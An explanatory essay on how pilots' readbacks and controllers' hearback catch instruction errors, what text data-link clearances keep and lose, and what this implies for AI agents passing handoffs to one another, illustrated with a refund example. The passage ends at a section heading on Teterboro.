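# How instructions are checked when AI agents message each other without a person restating them

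## What does a person check by repeating an instruction aloud?

In air traffic control, a pilot repeats an instruction to the controller who gave it, which is called a readback. The controller listens for errors in the readback and corrects them, which is called hearback. Together they take a few seconds of radio time.

AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, now pass instructions to one another too. One agent may take a person's request and send parts of it to others without any person restating it. Whether anything in these exchanges replaces the readback depends on what a readback does, and it does several things. Aviation is useful for distinguishing them because pilots and controllers have reported their misunderstandings in detail for decades. The analogy is limited because the people at each end of a radio call may notice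 that something sounds wrong, while an exchange between agents has no person at either end.

### One exchange, step by step

An air traffic controller who wants an arriving airliner at 11,000 feet radios, "Air Carrier 123, descend and maintain one one thousand." This is a clearance, an authorisation or instruction to an aircraft. The pilot answers, "Descending to one one thousand, Air Carrier 123," and starts down. Meanwhile, the controller compares the answer with the altitude on the flight strip, the controller's written record of the flight. If the two agree, the controller says nothing more.

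Suppose the pilot answers "Roger, one zero thousand for Air Carrier 123" instead. This is the example of a readback error in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998), a study of 386 incident reports that pilots and controllers filed voluntarily. The controller now has to interrupt, repeat the altitude and listen to a new readback. If the controller misses the error, the pilot descends to 10,000 feet believing the controller has agreed to it.

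Regulators give duties to both pilots and controllers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), which the UK keeps in its own amended version, requires crews always to read back levels, headings, speeds and runway clearances received by voice. The controller must listen and correct any discrepancy at once. Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC), the text messages that replace some voice exchanges, normally need no spoken readback. US practice puts more of the responsibility on the controller. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells controllers, in *Section 4. Radio and Interphone Communications* of its order for them, to ensure that whatever a pilot reads back is correct and includes a call sign. The FAA says only that pilots "should" read back altitudes, headings and runways, in *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*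 (2015) of its manual for pilots.

### Seven functions

An exchange of this kind can do seven separate jobs:

1. Delivery. A reply shows that the transmission reached a cockpit.
2. Addressee. The call sign in the reply shows which aircraft took the instruction.
3. Content. The repeated numbers show that the words survived the radio and the pilot's ear.
4. Understanding. The way the pilot phrases the reply gives some evidence that the pilot attached the right meaning to the words.
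5. Commitment. The pilot accepts the clearance and undertakes to fly it.
6. The sender's own mistakes. Controllers hear their instruction come back and can notice that it is not the one they meant to give.
7. Bystanders. Other crews on the frequency hear both halves and can speak up.

A reply can confirm some of these things without confirming the others. In one of the reports that Cardosi and colleagues collected, a first officer asked to fly direct to a navigation point. The controller answered "unable", but another pilot in the cockpit heard "when able". The first officer acknowledged with only the flight number. The controller could tell from that reply that the right flight had received the message, but not that a pilot had heard the refusal as permission.

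Commitment (function 5) depends on the pilot being free to refuse. The FAA makes pilots responsible for accepting or refusing a clearance, and expects them to request a different one if they think it is unsafe. A readback without an objection therefore counts as a promise to follow the clearance, but the controller still has to watch what the aircraft does.

People tend to forget function 6. Cardosi and colleagues describe the readback as a check on both what the controller said and what the controller meant to say, and they count failures of the second check separately, as "hearback Type II" errors. In one case, a controller wanted a heading of 050 degrees but said 200. The pilot read back 200, and the controller missed the error. Comparing the message sent with the message received would not have caught it, because the two were identical and only the controller knew the intended heading.

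Function 7 is the least formal. In *Section 2. Radio Communications Phraseology* of its pilot manual, the FAA asks pilots to monitor the frequency for potential conflicts with their own aircraft, especially on an active runway. Crews overhear other people's clearances because everyone shares a channel, but nobody gives them the job of checking those clearances.

### Why repeating the words does not prove understanding

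*Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), describes conversation in a way that closely fits the radio exchange. People who talk to each other build up common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and believe they share. They add to it in two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. Both are trying to reach the grounding criterion, a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. This criterion is low for chat about a film and high for an altitude.

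Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener may be in after someone speaks: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing but not hearing correctly, hearing correctly, and understanding. Repeating an instruction word for word is good evidence that the listener heard it correctly, but it may be very little evidence that they understood it. For some content this hardly matters. British callers who rang directory enquiries for a telephone number repeated it back over 70% of the time, and they only needed to get the digits right. A pilot repeating an altitude also has to know that the number is an altitude.

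In one case from Cardosi's collection, a busy controller told an aircraft to turn left to heading 270. The pilot replied "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took this to mean a turn from heading 310 to heading 270, but the pilot meant a descent from flight level 310 (about 31,000 feet) to flight level 270. The pilot descended and lost the required separation from other traffic. The pilot had repeated the right number without saying whether it was a heading or a flight level. Cardosi and colleagues recommend including that word in the readback, and they advise against replying with "Roger" and bare digits for the same reason.

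Clark and Brennan regard a fitting next move as excellent evidence that a listener has understood, and an unfitting one as evidence of misunderstanding. In their example of an unfitting move, a Marx Brothers joke, Miss Dimple asks Chico, "Where can I get a hold of you?" and he replies that he doesn't know, since he is very ticklish. His reply reveals the misunderstanding, which repeating her question exactly would not have done. For a pilot, the fitting next move is usually the manoeuvre itself, which the controller can follow on radar, but only after the aircraft has begun it.

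If every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, no conversation would end. On Clark and Brennan's account, people avoid this by treating continued attention or a relevant next remark as acknowledgement, with no separate confirmation. On the radio, a controller accepts a pilot's readback by saying nothing more to that pilot, but a controller who never heard the readback also says nothing.

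In *FAA v. NTSB* (1999), the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, describes a mistaken readback that the controller never heard. Near Los Angeles in June 1994, Captain Richard Merrell was cleared to 17,000 feet and read the clearance back correctly. About a minute later, the controller cleared a different flight to 23,000 feet. Merrell thought that clearance was his and read it back at the same moment as the crew it was meant for. The frequency carries only one transmission at a time, and his was lost without the buzz that usually signals an overlap. The controller heard one correct readback from the right aircraft and had nothing to correct. Merrell took the silence as confirmation. He had climbed to 18,200 feet and lost the standard separation before he could obey the controller's order to go back down.

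The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, excused the pilot because he had made an honest mistake and then given a readback that should have exposed it. The FAA disagreed. In *Pilot Responsibility for Compliance With Air Traffic Control Clearances and Instructions* (1999), it called readbacks "a redundancy" and said that giving one does not shift full responsibility to the controller. The court held that the NTSB should have deferred to the FAA's interpretation and reversed the NTSB's decision. Controllers may still feel responsible. One controller, writing in AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, says of a missed readback, "That's on me." But under the law, at least in the United States, a pilot who reads an instruction back still has the same duty to listen to it.

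### Tenerife

The deadliest failure of such an exchange came on 27 March 1977, when two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, were using the same runway at Tenerife. The tower gave the KLM crew a route clearance, which covers the path to fly after departure and does not permit takeoff. The crew read the route back and added that they were now "at takeoff", which could mean that they were in position or already rolling. The tower replied "OK", then told them to stand by for takeoff and wait for a call.

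The Pan Am crew was listening and, according to Aerocorner's *Tenerife 1977*, transmitted at that moment that they were still taxiing down the runway. The two transmissions interfered with each other and produced a squeal. Australian Aviation's *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe* (1979) gives a timed transcript in which the squeal covers the last 2.4 seconds of the tower's 3.6-second reply. The opening "OK" probably came before the squeal. The Pan Am crew spoke up as bystanders, as described in function 7, but their warning helped to drown out the tower's correction. The two planes collided, killing 583 people by Australian Aviation's count.

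The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), from Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, names the KLM captain's takeoff without clearance as the fundamental cause, so the readback does not explain the whole accident. The report also lists several chances to stop that he did not take, including a later radio call in which the Pan Am crew indicated that they were still on the runway. But the exchange shows that a correct repetition can accompany a misunderstanding. The unclear words were the ones the KLM crew added about what they were doing, and "OK" was a poor answer to them.

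### A refund with a spending limit

Suppose a company uses agents to handle refunds. Alice, a supervisor, types a request to refund order 81 and pay no more than $200. The request goes to the orchestrator, the agent that divides a user's request among other agents. It works out that the customer is owed $120 and sends a payments agent a handoff, which is a message, summary or plan that passes work from one agent to another. The payments agent then makes a tool call, a structured request that causes other software to act, and the payment system sends the money. The order number and the two sums come from an example in *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), which proposes messages that carry evidence for their claims.

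Two standards can carry this traffic. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how the orchestrator and the payments agent find each other, exchange messages and keep track of long tasks. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, here the refund system. Both can run over connections that authenticate the sender, which helps the payments agent know where a message came from, and a returned reply performs function 1. But as Ghosh points out, neither standard lets the receiver independently check what the sender says it has done. If the handoff contains the sentence "Alice approved refunds up to $200", a signature proves that the orchestrator sent the sentence, but not that Alice approved that amount rather than, say, $20.

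Without agents, Alice would have telephoned a clerk in accounts. The clerk would quite likely have repeated "order eighty-one, up to two hundred dollars" before acting, since dollar amounts are on Clark and Brennan's list of things people take care to get word for word. Alice could then have caught the clerk's mistake or her own. With agents, her part ends when she sends the request. The orchestrator rewords it, and the payments agent acts on the new wording. Alice sees neither the handoff nor the tool call unless someone has built in a step that shows them to her.

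Agents that exchange text avoid some of the pilot's radio problems. Text has no static, and two messages sent at the same instant need not erase each other. But agents can still misread a number that has no unit. In Ghosh's example, the software stores amounts in cents, so a limit of $200 becomes 20000. If one agent passed on a refund limit as "20000" without a unit, the number would be ambiguous in the same way as "270". Both agents would have the same digits, but one might read them as dollars and allow a payment a hundred times too large.

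Having the payments agent repeat the handoff would not settle that, and the repetition would be weaker evidence than a pilot's. A pilot who repeats an altitude has at least held it in mind for a moment, but software can return an exact copy of a sentence regardless of what it does next. A restatement in different terms ("I will refund $120 to the customer on order 81; the most I may pay is $200") would be more useful, provided that whatever receives it compares it with what Alice asked for.

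Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) tested spoken confirmation in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their 32 participants gave instructions to robots that either confirmed aloud what they had understood or just acted, and that interpreted the instruction either correctly or incorrectly. Participants found it least effort when a robot silently did the right thing. When a robot silently did the wrong thing, they had to find and fix the error themselves, and in tasks where mistakes had serious consequences they valued the extra talk. Those participants were in the room watching the robot, whereas in the refund case the first person to notice a misreading may be whoever reconciles the accounts at the end of the month.

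## How many errors does voice readback catch, and how many does it miss?

In recordings of routine American air traffic communications, pilots read back fewer than one instruction in a hundred wrongly, and controllers corrected about two thirds of those mistakes. These figures come mainly from three studies that Kim Cardosi led in the 1990s at the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation. Former controllers and pilots listened to the recordings and compared each instruction with the pilot's reply.

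*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered eight centres that handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered ten airport towers. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered eight approach facilities, which guide aircraft into and out of busy airports. In each of these three studies, about half the hours were busy and half were moderately busy. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) repeated the en route count on ten hours of recordings from June 2016.

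| Study | Hours | Instructions | Wrong readbacks | Errors the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, en route | 47 | 3,576 | 27 (0.76%) | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi, towers | 48 | 8,444 | 19 (0.23%) | 7 (37%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues, approach | 48 | 9,409 | 81 (0.86%) | 32 (40%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues, en route | 10 | 1,169 | 9 (0.77%) | 2 (22%) |

(The hours come from the methods sections. The abstracts of the first two reports give one hour more.)

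In the three older studies together, controllers corrected 85 of 127 wrong readbacks. They did worse on the ground frequency, which handles taxiing aircraft. Cardosi and colleagues, in their later study of incident reports, put the share corrected there at 50%. En route controllers appear to correct the largest share, but this is based on very few errors. One more miss at Kansas City would have raised the share missed there from 22% to 33%. The en route rate of wrong readbacks is better established, since it barely changed in more than twenty years.

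### What happens to 10,000 instructions

In the approach study, which found the most errors, pilots read back about 86 of every 10,000 instructions wrongly. Controllers corrected 52 of these errors but did not correct the other 34, or roughly one in every 290 instructions.

Those 34 do not include every misunderstanding, because a controller can only correct what a pilot repeats. Of every 10,000 approach instructions, pilots read back 6,000 in full and 2,600 in part. They only acknowledged 500, for instance with "roger", did not answer 200, and replied to the other 700 in some other way, such as with a question. If a pilot misheard a heading and did not repeat it, the analysts would probably never have known, because they listened to one position for an hour at a time and did not follow the flight to the next frequency.

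Pilots also prevented errors by asking the controller to repeat all or part of an instruction. They did this about 135 times per 10,000, more than twice as often as controllers corrected a readback. Some of those pilots had probably heard correctly and only wanted to be sure, but Cardosi and colleagues regard each request as an error averted. They advise pilots to ask when in doubt rather than read back a guess and hope the controller will correct any mistake.

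A pilot can read an instruction back correctly and still carry it out wrongly. One pilot on the approach tapes repeated a radio frequency correctly but dialled a different one, and had to call back to ask for it again.

### Longer messages

A long instruction gives a pilot more to remember. Cardosi measured length by counting the separate pieces of information in each call. "Turn left heading 090" counts as two in the en route study, because the pilot could get either the direction or the number wrong. The error rate for en route clearances was 0.4% with one piece, 0.7% with three and 1.4% with four. Clearances with five or more pieces made up only 4% of the total but 26% of the errors. On the approach tapes, the rate rose from 0.7% for one piece to 3.6% for five, then fell back to 0.7% for six.

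In the towers, message length made little difference to readback errors. Pilots made no errors in reading back the longest messages, those with nine or more pieces of information. Cardosi suggests that they could already roughly predict the messages from standard procedures, recorded airport information and the calls they overheard to other aircraft.

Findings like these led to the recommendation that controllers send shorter messages, according to a later FAA analysis of 51 hours of en route traffic. Cardosi and colleagues set the limit at four instructions per transmission. The limit exists because human memory is limited, so it does not carry over directly to an agent, which can reread the full text of a handoff while it works.

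### Why other counts come out higher

Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, cite published error rates ranging from 1% to about 6% of communications. These rates depend heavily on what the analysts count, so the differences don't necessarily reflect how careful the pilots were.

Cardosi counted a readback as wrong only if the pilot said something different from the controller. If the pilot left something out, the readback counted as partial. A quarter of the approach replies were partial, so counting omissions as errors would have produced a much higher error count from the same tapes. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), which has language models judge readbacks by how serious the error is, treats a missing heading as an error because the controller cannot verify that the aircraft will fly the right track.

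In the approach study, pilots also answered 79 times with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and 53% of these discrepancies went uncorrected. Cardosi and colleagues list them separately from the 81 wrong readbacks. Including them would double the error rate to 1.7% and raise the uncorrected share from 40% to about 46%.

The error rate also depends on whether slips of the tongue count as errors. A tower controller told a pilot to cross runway 29 Left, and the pilot read back 29 Right, the runway the aircraft had just landed on. Cardosi left the case out, having decided that the pilot had only misspoken. The choice of denominator has a smaller effect. The 81 errors are 0.86% of all the approach instructions but 1.0% of those that pilots read back.

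The uncorrected share is the less reliable of the two figures because a controller who hears a harmless omission may let it pass on purpose. If analysts count such omissions as errors, they will find a high error rate and a very low correction rate, even if controllers caught most of the dangerous mistakes. Studies can be safely compared only if they define errors in the same way. This also applies to studies that count errors in handoffs between AI agents.

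### Why controllers miss errors

Controllers hear a correct readback more than 99% of the time, and people tend to hear what they expect. In one of the three misses on the en route tapes, a controller cleared an aircraft down to 12,000 feet. The pilot read back "out of two zero zero for two thousand", and the controller gave the local altimeter setting without correcting the error. On the approach tapes, a controller assigned a heading of 310 and a speed of 210 knots. The pilot swapped the two numbers in the readback, and the controller did not notice.

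How often controllers miss an error also depends on what the number refers to. Approach controllers missed 55% of wrong headings but 21% of wrong altitudes and 24% of wrong frequencies. Cardosi and colleagues suggest this may be because controllers assign the same altitudes and frequencies repeatedly. If so, familiarity helps controllers catch errors when it makes a wrong value stand out.

One readback error can also keep a controller from noticing another. In one case, an en route pilot read back both the speed and the altimeter setting incorrectly. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last, but missed the speed, which was 100 knots too high.

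A heavy workload makes readback less reliable, because controllers are often planning their next call while a pilot reads back the last one. Cardosi and colleagues quote a controller who missed a readback while briefing a replacement and taking information from a supervisor. Controllers on a crowded frequency also tend to talk faster. In a laboratory test that Cardosi and colleagues describe, readback errors and requests for repeats rose from 5% to 12% of instructions when the speaking rate rose from 156 to 210 words a minute.

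Similar call signs were the most common factor in the incident reports, appearing in 15% of them, ahead of pilots' expectations (13%) and controllers' workload (11%). People usually file these reports after something has gone wrong, so the percentages do not show how often each factor causes trouble in ordinary traffic. The tower tapes, though, include a case in which two flights of the same airline, 218 and 1018, were approaching the same runway. The tower cleared the nearer one to land, and the other accepted the clearance. A controller who listens only to the content of such a readback will not notice the error.

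### When the instruction itself is wrong

The tape counts leave out hearback Type II errors, where the pilot correctly repeats a wrong instruction. Analysts cannot reliably count these from a tape because it does not record what the controller meant to say. Cardosi and colleagues found 73 of them in the incident reports they studied, 18% of all the communication errors. Aircraft lost standard separation in 32% of these cases and deviated from their altitude in 30%.

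Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to check readbacks against the flight strip for this reason. Sometimes the pilot notices the error. On the approach tapes, a controller gave flight 51 a speed restriction meant for flight 1751 of the same airline. The pilot of flight 51 asked, "Was that for XX 51?", and the controller then gave the instruction to the right aircraft.

The same thing could happen in the refund example if the orchestrator changed Alice's $200 limit to $2,000 and the payments agent correctly repeated $2,000. A controller is better placed to notice the error because they keep track of the traffic, so a wrong number may sound odd to them.

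### Software that listens for readback errors

Several groups have built software to catch the errors that controllers miss. The European project HAAWAII tested its system on recordings from British and Icelandic air traffic control. The software transcribes speech, converts the transcript into standard commands, and compares the controller's commands with the pilot's. It needs the middle step because pilots shorten and reorder what they repeat. In an example from Helmke and colleagues, the controller says "one eight zero knots" and "one one eight decimal seven zero zero", and the pilot correctly replies with "one eighty" and "one eighteen seven".

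Pilots' speech is also harder to transcribe than controllers'. On the Icelandic recordings, the software got 10.4% of pilots' words wrong, compared with 2.9% of controllers'. It Correctly extracted 71% of pilots' commands and 92% of controllers'.

*Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII* (Jameel and Helmke, 2023) reports a test on 87 wrong readbacks and 2,200 correct ones. Hand-written rules caught 72 errors with 163 false alarms. A machine-learning model caught only 37, with 133 false alarms, although the team had generated 129,000 synthetic examples to train it. The two methods combined caught 71 errors (82%) with 145 false alarms, so 67% of their alarms were false.

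Jameel and Helmke compare the 82% with a human detection rate of 40–60%. That baseline seems low for en route work, where the American controllers corrected 78% of errors in one study and 89% in the other. The comparison also does not show how many of the 71 errors the controllers had already caught, and a warning is only useful for the ones they missed.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in live traffic, where errors are rarer. Wrong readbacks made up 3.8% of the HAAWAII test set. If the system performed equally well on 10,000 readbacks with the 0.86% error rate of the American approach study, it would catch about 70 of the 86 errors and raise about 650 false alarms. Nine in ten alarms would be false, and controllers would probably learn to ignore them. In a separate trial, Helmke and colleagues had six Icelandic controllers produce artificial errors. The system detected 80% of them,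 and only 11% of its alarms were false. But the share of false alarms depends heavily on how common errors are, so a trial with staged errors is a poor guide to a normal shift.

Newer systems use large language models. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the text of an instruction and its readback, along with similar examples, and has it compare the intentions and key values, explain any mismatch and suggest a correction. The paper reports 91.05% detection accuracy on partly synthetic exchanges. But accuracy is a poor guide to how many errors a system catches. HAAWAII's machine-learning model was 92% accurate while missing more than half the errors, and a program that approved every readback on the American approach tapes would have been about 99% accurate.

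*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) instead uses one model to transcribe each call from audio and tag the speaker, call sign, command and value. In one of its examples, the pilot omits the airline's name from the call sign but repeats the frequency correctly, and the readback comparison finds no error. Cardosi would have recorded a partial call sign, so designers of such software face the same choices about definitions as the people who analysed the tapes.

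To catch Type II errors as well, software would need some evidence of what the controller intended, or at least of what makes sense for that aircraft. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which readback monitoring became more effective when the system also had the flight's status.

The HAAWAII team connected its prototype to live voice and radar data in the Reykjavik operations room in June 2022. The team still had to decide, among other things, whether to show alerts to the controller or to a supervisor. *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an air traffic control provider in the United States plans to use AI to transcribe communications, investigate incidents and train controllers. A false alarm does less harm in an investigation, where someone has time to replay the recording.

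## Which errors disappeared and which appeared when clearances moved from voice to text?

With controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), the controller sends some clearances as text, and the crew answers by pressing a button. This eliminates errors caused by mishearing those clearances. But the crew no longer reads them back, so the controller can't hear how the crew understood them. Crews also make new mistakes, often by reading the clearance they expected rather than the one on the screen.

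### How a text clearance works

To tell an airliner to climb to flight level 360, a controller selects a standard message, fills in the level and sends it to that aircraft alone. The sending software attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the message. The aircraft's equipment repeats the calculation and rejects the message as corrupted if the result differs. Otherwise a chime sounds and the crew opens the message on a cockpit display, where a long message can take up several pages.

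The crew has three main replies. WILCO ("will comply") accepts the clearance, UNABLE refuses it, and STANDBY asks for more time, after which the crew must still send a WILCO or an UNABLE. Cardosi and Lennertz (2017), in *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System*, tell crews to refuse the whole message if they cannot comply with every part of it. They expect crews flying between airports to have time to read, discuss and answer most messages within a minute.

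According to L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook US Domestic En Route CPDLC* (2026), every message needs a response. A timer starts when the message goes out, and the controller gets an alert if it expires before the crew replies. Crews get more time to answer messages that load a route, because they have to check the route.

The crew loads a route by pressing a prompt that copies it from the message into the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. Pilots enter other clearances by hand, though which ones load automatically varies by aircraft. Accepting a clearance and loading it are usually separate steps, so a crew can do one without the other.

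### What WILCO confirms

WILCO does some of the jobs of a spoken readback, but not all of them:

| Job of the readback | What happens with WILCO |
|---|---|
| Delivery | Kept. A missing reply triggers an alert. |
| Addressee | Kept. The system sends the message to one aircraft and matches the reply to it. |
| Content | Partly kept. The checksum protects the text as far as the display, but the reply does not show what the crew read. |
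| Understanding | Lost. The reply is the same whatever the crew thinks the message means. |
| Commitment | Kept. The crew accepts the clearance and can refuse it. |
| The sender's own mistakes | Mostly lost. Controllers can reread what they sent, but nobody repeats it to them. |
| Bystanders | Lost. Other crews do not see the message. |

Cardosi and Lennertz (2022), in *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, describe a crew that sent WILCO ("will comply") and then flew the original route. The controller could not have detected the error from that reply, because a crew flying the right route would have sent the same one.

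If the payments agent in the refund example answered the orchestrator's handoff with "accepted", the reply would have the same gaps. It would show that the handoff had arrived, but not whether the agent had read the limit as $200 or $20,000. It might also be a weaker commitment than a WILCO, because a pilot who sends one is responsible for flying the clearance, whereas the software around a model may send "accepted" before the model has processed the message.

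### Errors that text removes

Text prevents the errors that static, a controller's accent or fast speech can cause. A crew also cannot mistake another flight's clearance for its own, as Captain Merrell did near Los Angeles, because the message never appears in its cockpit. One crew in the 2017 North Atlantic records climbed on an instruction meant for another aircraft, but it came by voice. Aviation Week's *Checklist* also lists transposed call signs among the errors that text reduces. A controller can still send a message to the wrong aircraft, and the crew that receives it may have no reason to doubt it.

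Pilots can also reread a text clearance, which they can't do with a spoken one. One crew over the North Atlantic climbed too early and learned why when they reread the original message and saw a start time they had missed.

Loading a route from the message removes another source of error, because a pilot who types it by hand can get any character wrong. In its notice *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, the American pilots' union ALPA expects loadable routes to reduce typing errors and confusion between the names of navigation points.

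Over the ocean, CPDLC also removes an intermediary. Controllers there often have no direct voice contact with aircraft, so a radio operator relays voice clearances. In one case, a controller told the operator that an aircraft should start climbing at one position and reach flight level 430 by another. The operator left out the starting position, and the aircraft climbed four minutes early. An orchestrator that rewords Alice's request has the same role as the radio operator, so handoffs between agents can reintroduce the kind of intermediary that CPDLC removed.

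Long messages remain a problem in text. In a 1992 experiment summarised by Cardosi and Lennertz (2022), McGann, Lozito and Corker tested pilots on text clearances. The pilots either repeated a clearance from memory or judged whether one item had changed since the previous clearance. They did worse with three pieces of information than with two, and worse again with four. Text helps with a long message only if the pilot rereads it.

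### How many readback errors has text prevented?

The FAA's *NAC Data Comm* (2024), a December update for an advisory committee, credits text with preventing more than 316,570 readback errors in departure clearances since 2016, across 21.34 million flights. It also credits text with preventing more than 1.8 million readback errors in messages to aircraft en route since 2019, across 9.09 million flights.

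Both totals must be estimates, because nobody can count errors that did not happen. The FAA does not give its method, but the natural one is to multiply the number of clearances sent as text by the share that pilots would have read back wrongly over the radio. Dividing each total by the number of clearances shows roughly what share the FAA must have assumed.

The departure total is one error for every 67 flights, or 1.5%. That rate is plausible for a long clearance, since Cardosi found an error rate of 1.4% for en route clearances with four pieces of information.

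The en route total is harder to explain, because it comes to one error for every five flights. At the 0.77% error rate of the Kansas City recordings, that would take about 26 text messages per flight. But the FAA also estimates that text saved 48 seconds of radio time per flight en route (7.2 million minutes in total), which is too short for 26 spoken exchanges. If an exchange takes ten seconds, text replaced about five per flight, and pilots would have had to get about 4% of them wrong. Some published error rates are that high, though they may count omissions.

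Neither total measures how many dangerous mistakes were avoided. In the two en route tape studies, controllers corrected 31 of 36 wrong readbacks, so most of the prevented errors would probably have taken only a few seconds of radio time to fix. The totals also leave out the new mistakes that crews make with text.

### Altitude deviations over the North Atlantic

In 2017, the agency that monitors North Atlantic airspace received reports of 107 large height deviations, in which an aircraft strays at least 300 feet from its cleared level. *The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations* (Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost, 2019) examined the 46 that reviewers had attributed to pilots. Text messages (CPDLC) were involved in 26 and voice in 10, and the medium was unknown in the other 10.

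This does not mean that text is more dangerous than voice, because the error rates depend on how many clearances went by each medium, and the number sent by voice is unknown. If CPDLC carried 90% of clearances, a voice clearance was about three and a half times as likely as a text clearance to end in a deviation. If it carried half, a text clearance was 2.6 times as likely as a voice clearance to end in one. The ten unknown cases could change either result.

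A later count has the same limitation. In 2020, the North Atlantic planning group recorded 133 height and route deviations. It attributed seven to wrong voice readbacks that the controller did not correct, and another seven to confusion over CPDLC route messages.

In 20 of the 46 deviations described for 2017, the crew climbed without any clearance. Six of those crews had asked for a higher level but not received it. Nine of the 46 involved a conditional clearance, which a crew must carry out only at, or complete by, a stated time or place.

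### Why crews miss "AT [time]"

Airliners get lighter as they burn fuel over the ocean, so their crews ask to climb. If other traffic is in the way, the controller may issue a clearance to climb at a later time. In one message that Cardosi and Lennertz reproduce, the controller told a crew to stay at flight level 380, start climbing at 02:05 and be at flight level 390 by 02:10. The crew reported level at 390 at 01:45, twenty minutes before the climb should have started.

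From January 2014 to June 2018, New York's oceanic centre reported 35 altitude deviations that Lennertz and colleagues attribute to pilots. Fifteen crews climbed early, all after a conditional clearance, and at least 14 of them had received it as text over CPDLC. In 12 of the 15 cases, the message combined "AT [time] CLIMB TO [level]" with "CLIMB TO REACH [level] BY [time]".

Crews receive the "BY" instruction far more often than the "AT" instruction. In 2017, New York sent the first 50,695 times and the second 1,319 times, a ratio of 38 to 1. A crew that receives only the "BY" instruction can start climbing at once. Lennertz and colleagues conclude that when a message with both leads to a deviation, the pilots most likely noticed the familiar "BY" instruction and overlooked the rare "AT" instruction before it. One pilot who climbed early had never received an "AT" climb clearance in six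 years of using CPDLC.

Other things make the mistake more likely. The crew has often asked for the higher level and is waiting for permission. Some pilots who made the mistake were tired from flying through the night. A controller can stress the words "at time" on the radio, but not in a standard text message. At the time of the study, no airliner had a system that could load a timed climb and hold it until the right moment. Some aircraft reminded the crew when the time came, but nothing stopped the crew from climbing early.

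Lennertz and colleagues expect about one large height deviation for every 600 messages that combine the two instructions. The estimate is rough because New York sends nearly all of these messages and the 2017 figure can be based on only two or three events. It also cannot be compared with the rate at which pilots read back approach instructions wrongly and are not corrected, which is one in 290, because a wrong readback does not always lead to a deviation.

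One remedy, which Portugal proposed in 2010 and the international manual for data link adopted, is to begin the message with "MAINTAIN" and the current level. This does not always prevent early climbs, since 11 of New York's 15 apparently followed a message that began this way. It may still help, because New York left the opening out of fewer than 5% of its combined messages but out of about four of the 15 that preceded early climbs. The comparison is rough because three of those 15 messages did not include the "BY" instruction. Some crews had taken "BY" to mean when they should start the climb, and newer message sets replace it with "BEFORE TIME". They also spell out "AT TIME".

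A condition in a text clearance can also expire before the crew reads it. In one New York case, the deadline for reaching the new level had already passed when the message arrived. Pilots hear a spoken clearance almost at once, but a text clearance may wait before they see it, just as a message may wait in an AI agent's queue.

Lennertz and colleagues say that ground software could hold a clearance until the crew can act on it, but that nobody has explored this because of the expected cost and complexity. It would be easier to hold a refund that should go out only after the customer returns the goods. The payment software could wait for the warehouse to record the return, so no agent would have to remember the condition.

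### Seeing the expected clearance

Cardosi and Lennertz looked for similar mistakes in more than 4,000 occurrence reports filed with the FAA from 2018 to 2021. Only some of these reports described CPDLC errors; many involved voice, and others were about weather or equipment. The researchers also studied 85 reports from pilots who mentioned CPDLC and had strayed from their altitude or clearance. Together, the two sets show what kinds of mistakes crews make, but they can't show how often those mistakes happen.

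Many crews misread a clearance as giving the altitude they had requested. One crew at flight level 370 requested 390, received a clearance to 380 and climbed to 390. Controllers are now advised to answer UNABLE, with a reason, before offering another level. This does not always prevent the error. Another crew requested flight level 390 because of weather, received "unable" because of traffic, and started to climb anyway. The pilot later said they had misread the reply.

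Some crews mistook a controller's question for a clearance. A controller who wants to plan ahead can send "WHEN CAN YOU ACCEPT" and a level. One crew replied that they could accept the level now, and began to climb. The standard reply includes a time, which makes it look more like an answer, but one crew that used it still climbed without a clearance. *NAT OPS Bulletin 2017 002*, from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, warns that STANDBY may appear on the same screen as the crew's own request, and that the crew can mistake the request for a new clearance.

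Small changes are easy to miss. When a controller changed one point on a route from 49° north to 48° north, both pilots overlooked it. Crews also sometimes receive a "revised" route identical to the one they already have, so they learn to expect no change.

An older survey suggests these experiences are not unusual. In 2001, Smith and colleagues asked 318 Boeing 747 pilots about text clearances. Of those who had received clearances with several elements, 20% had overlooked part of one at least once. Of those who had received conditional clearances, 21% had misunderstood one. But 36% had rejected a clearance because they could not tell what it meant, and 62% had switched to voice to settle a question. The controller cannot tell from a WILCO whether the crew has misunderstood, so crews with doubts often have to raise them themselves.

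### Teterboro and the missing departure route

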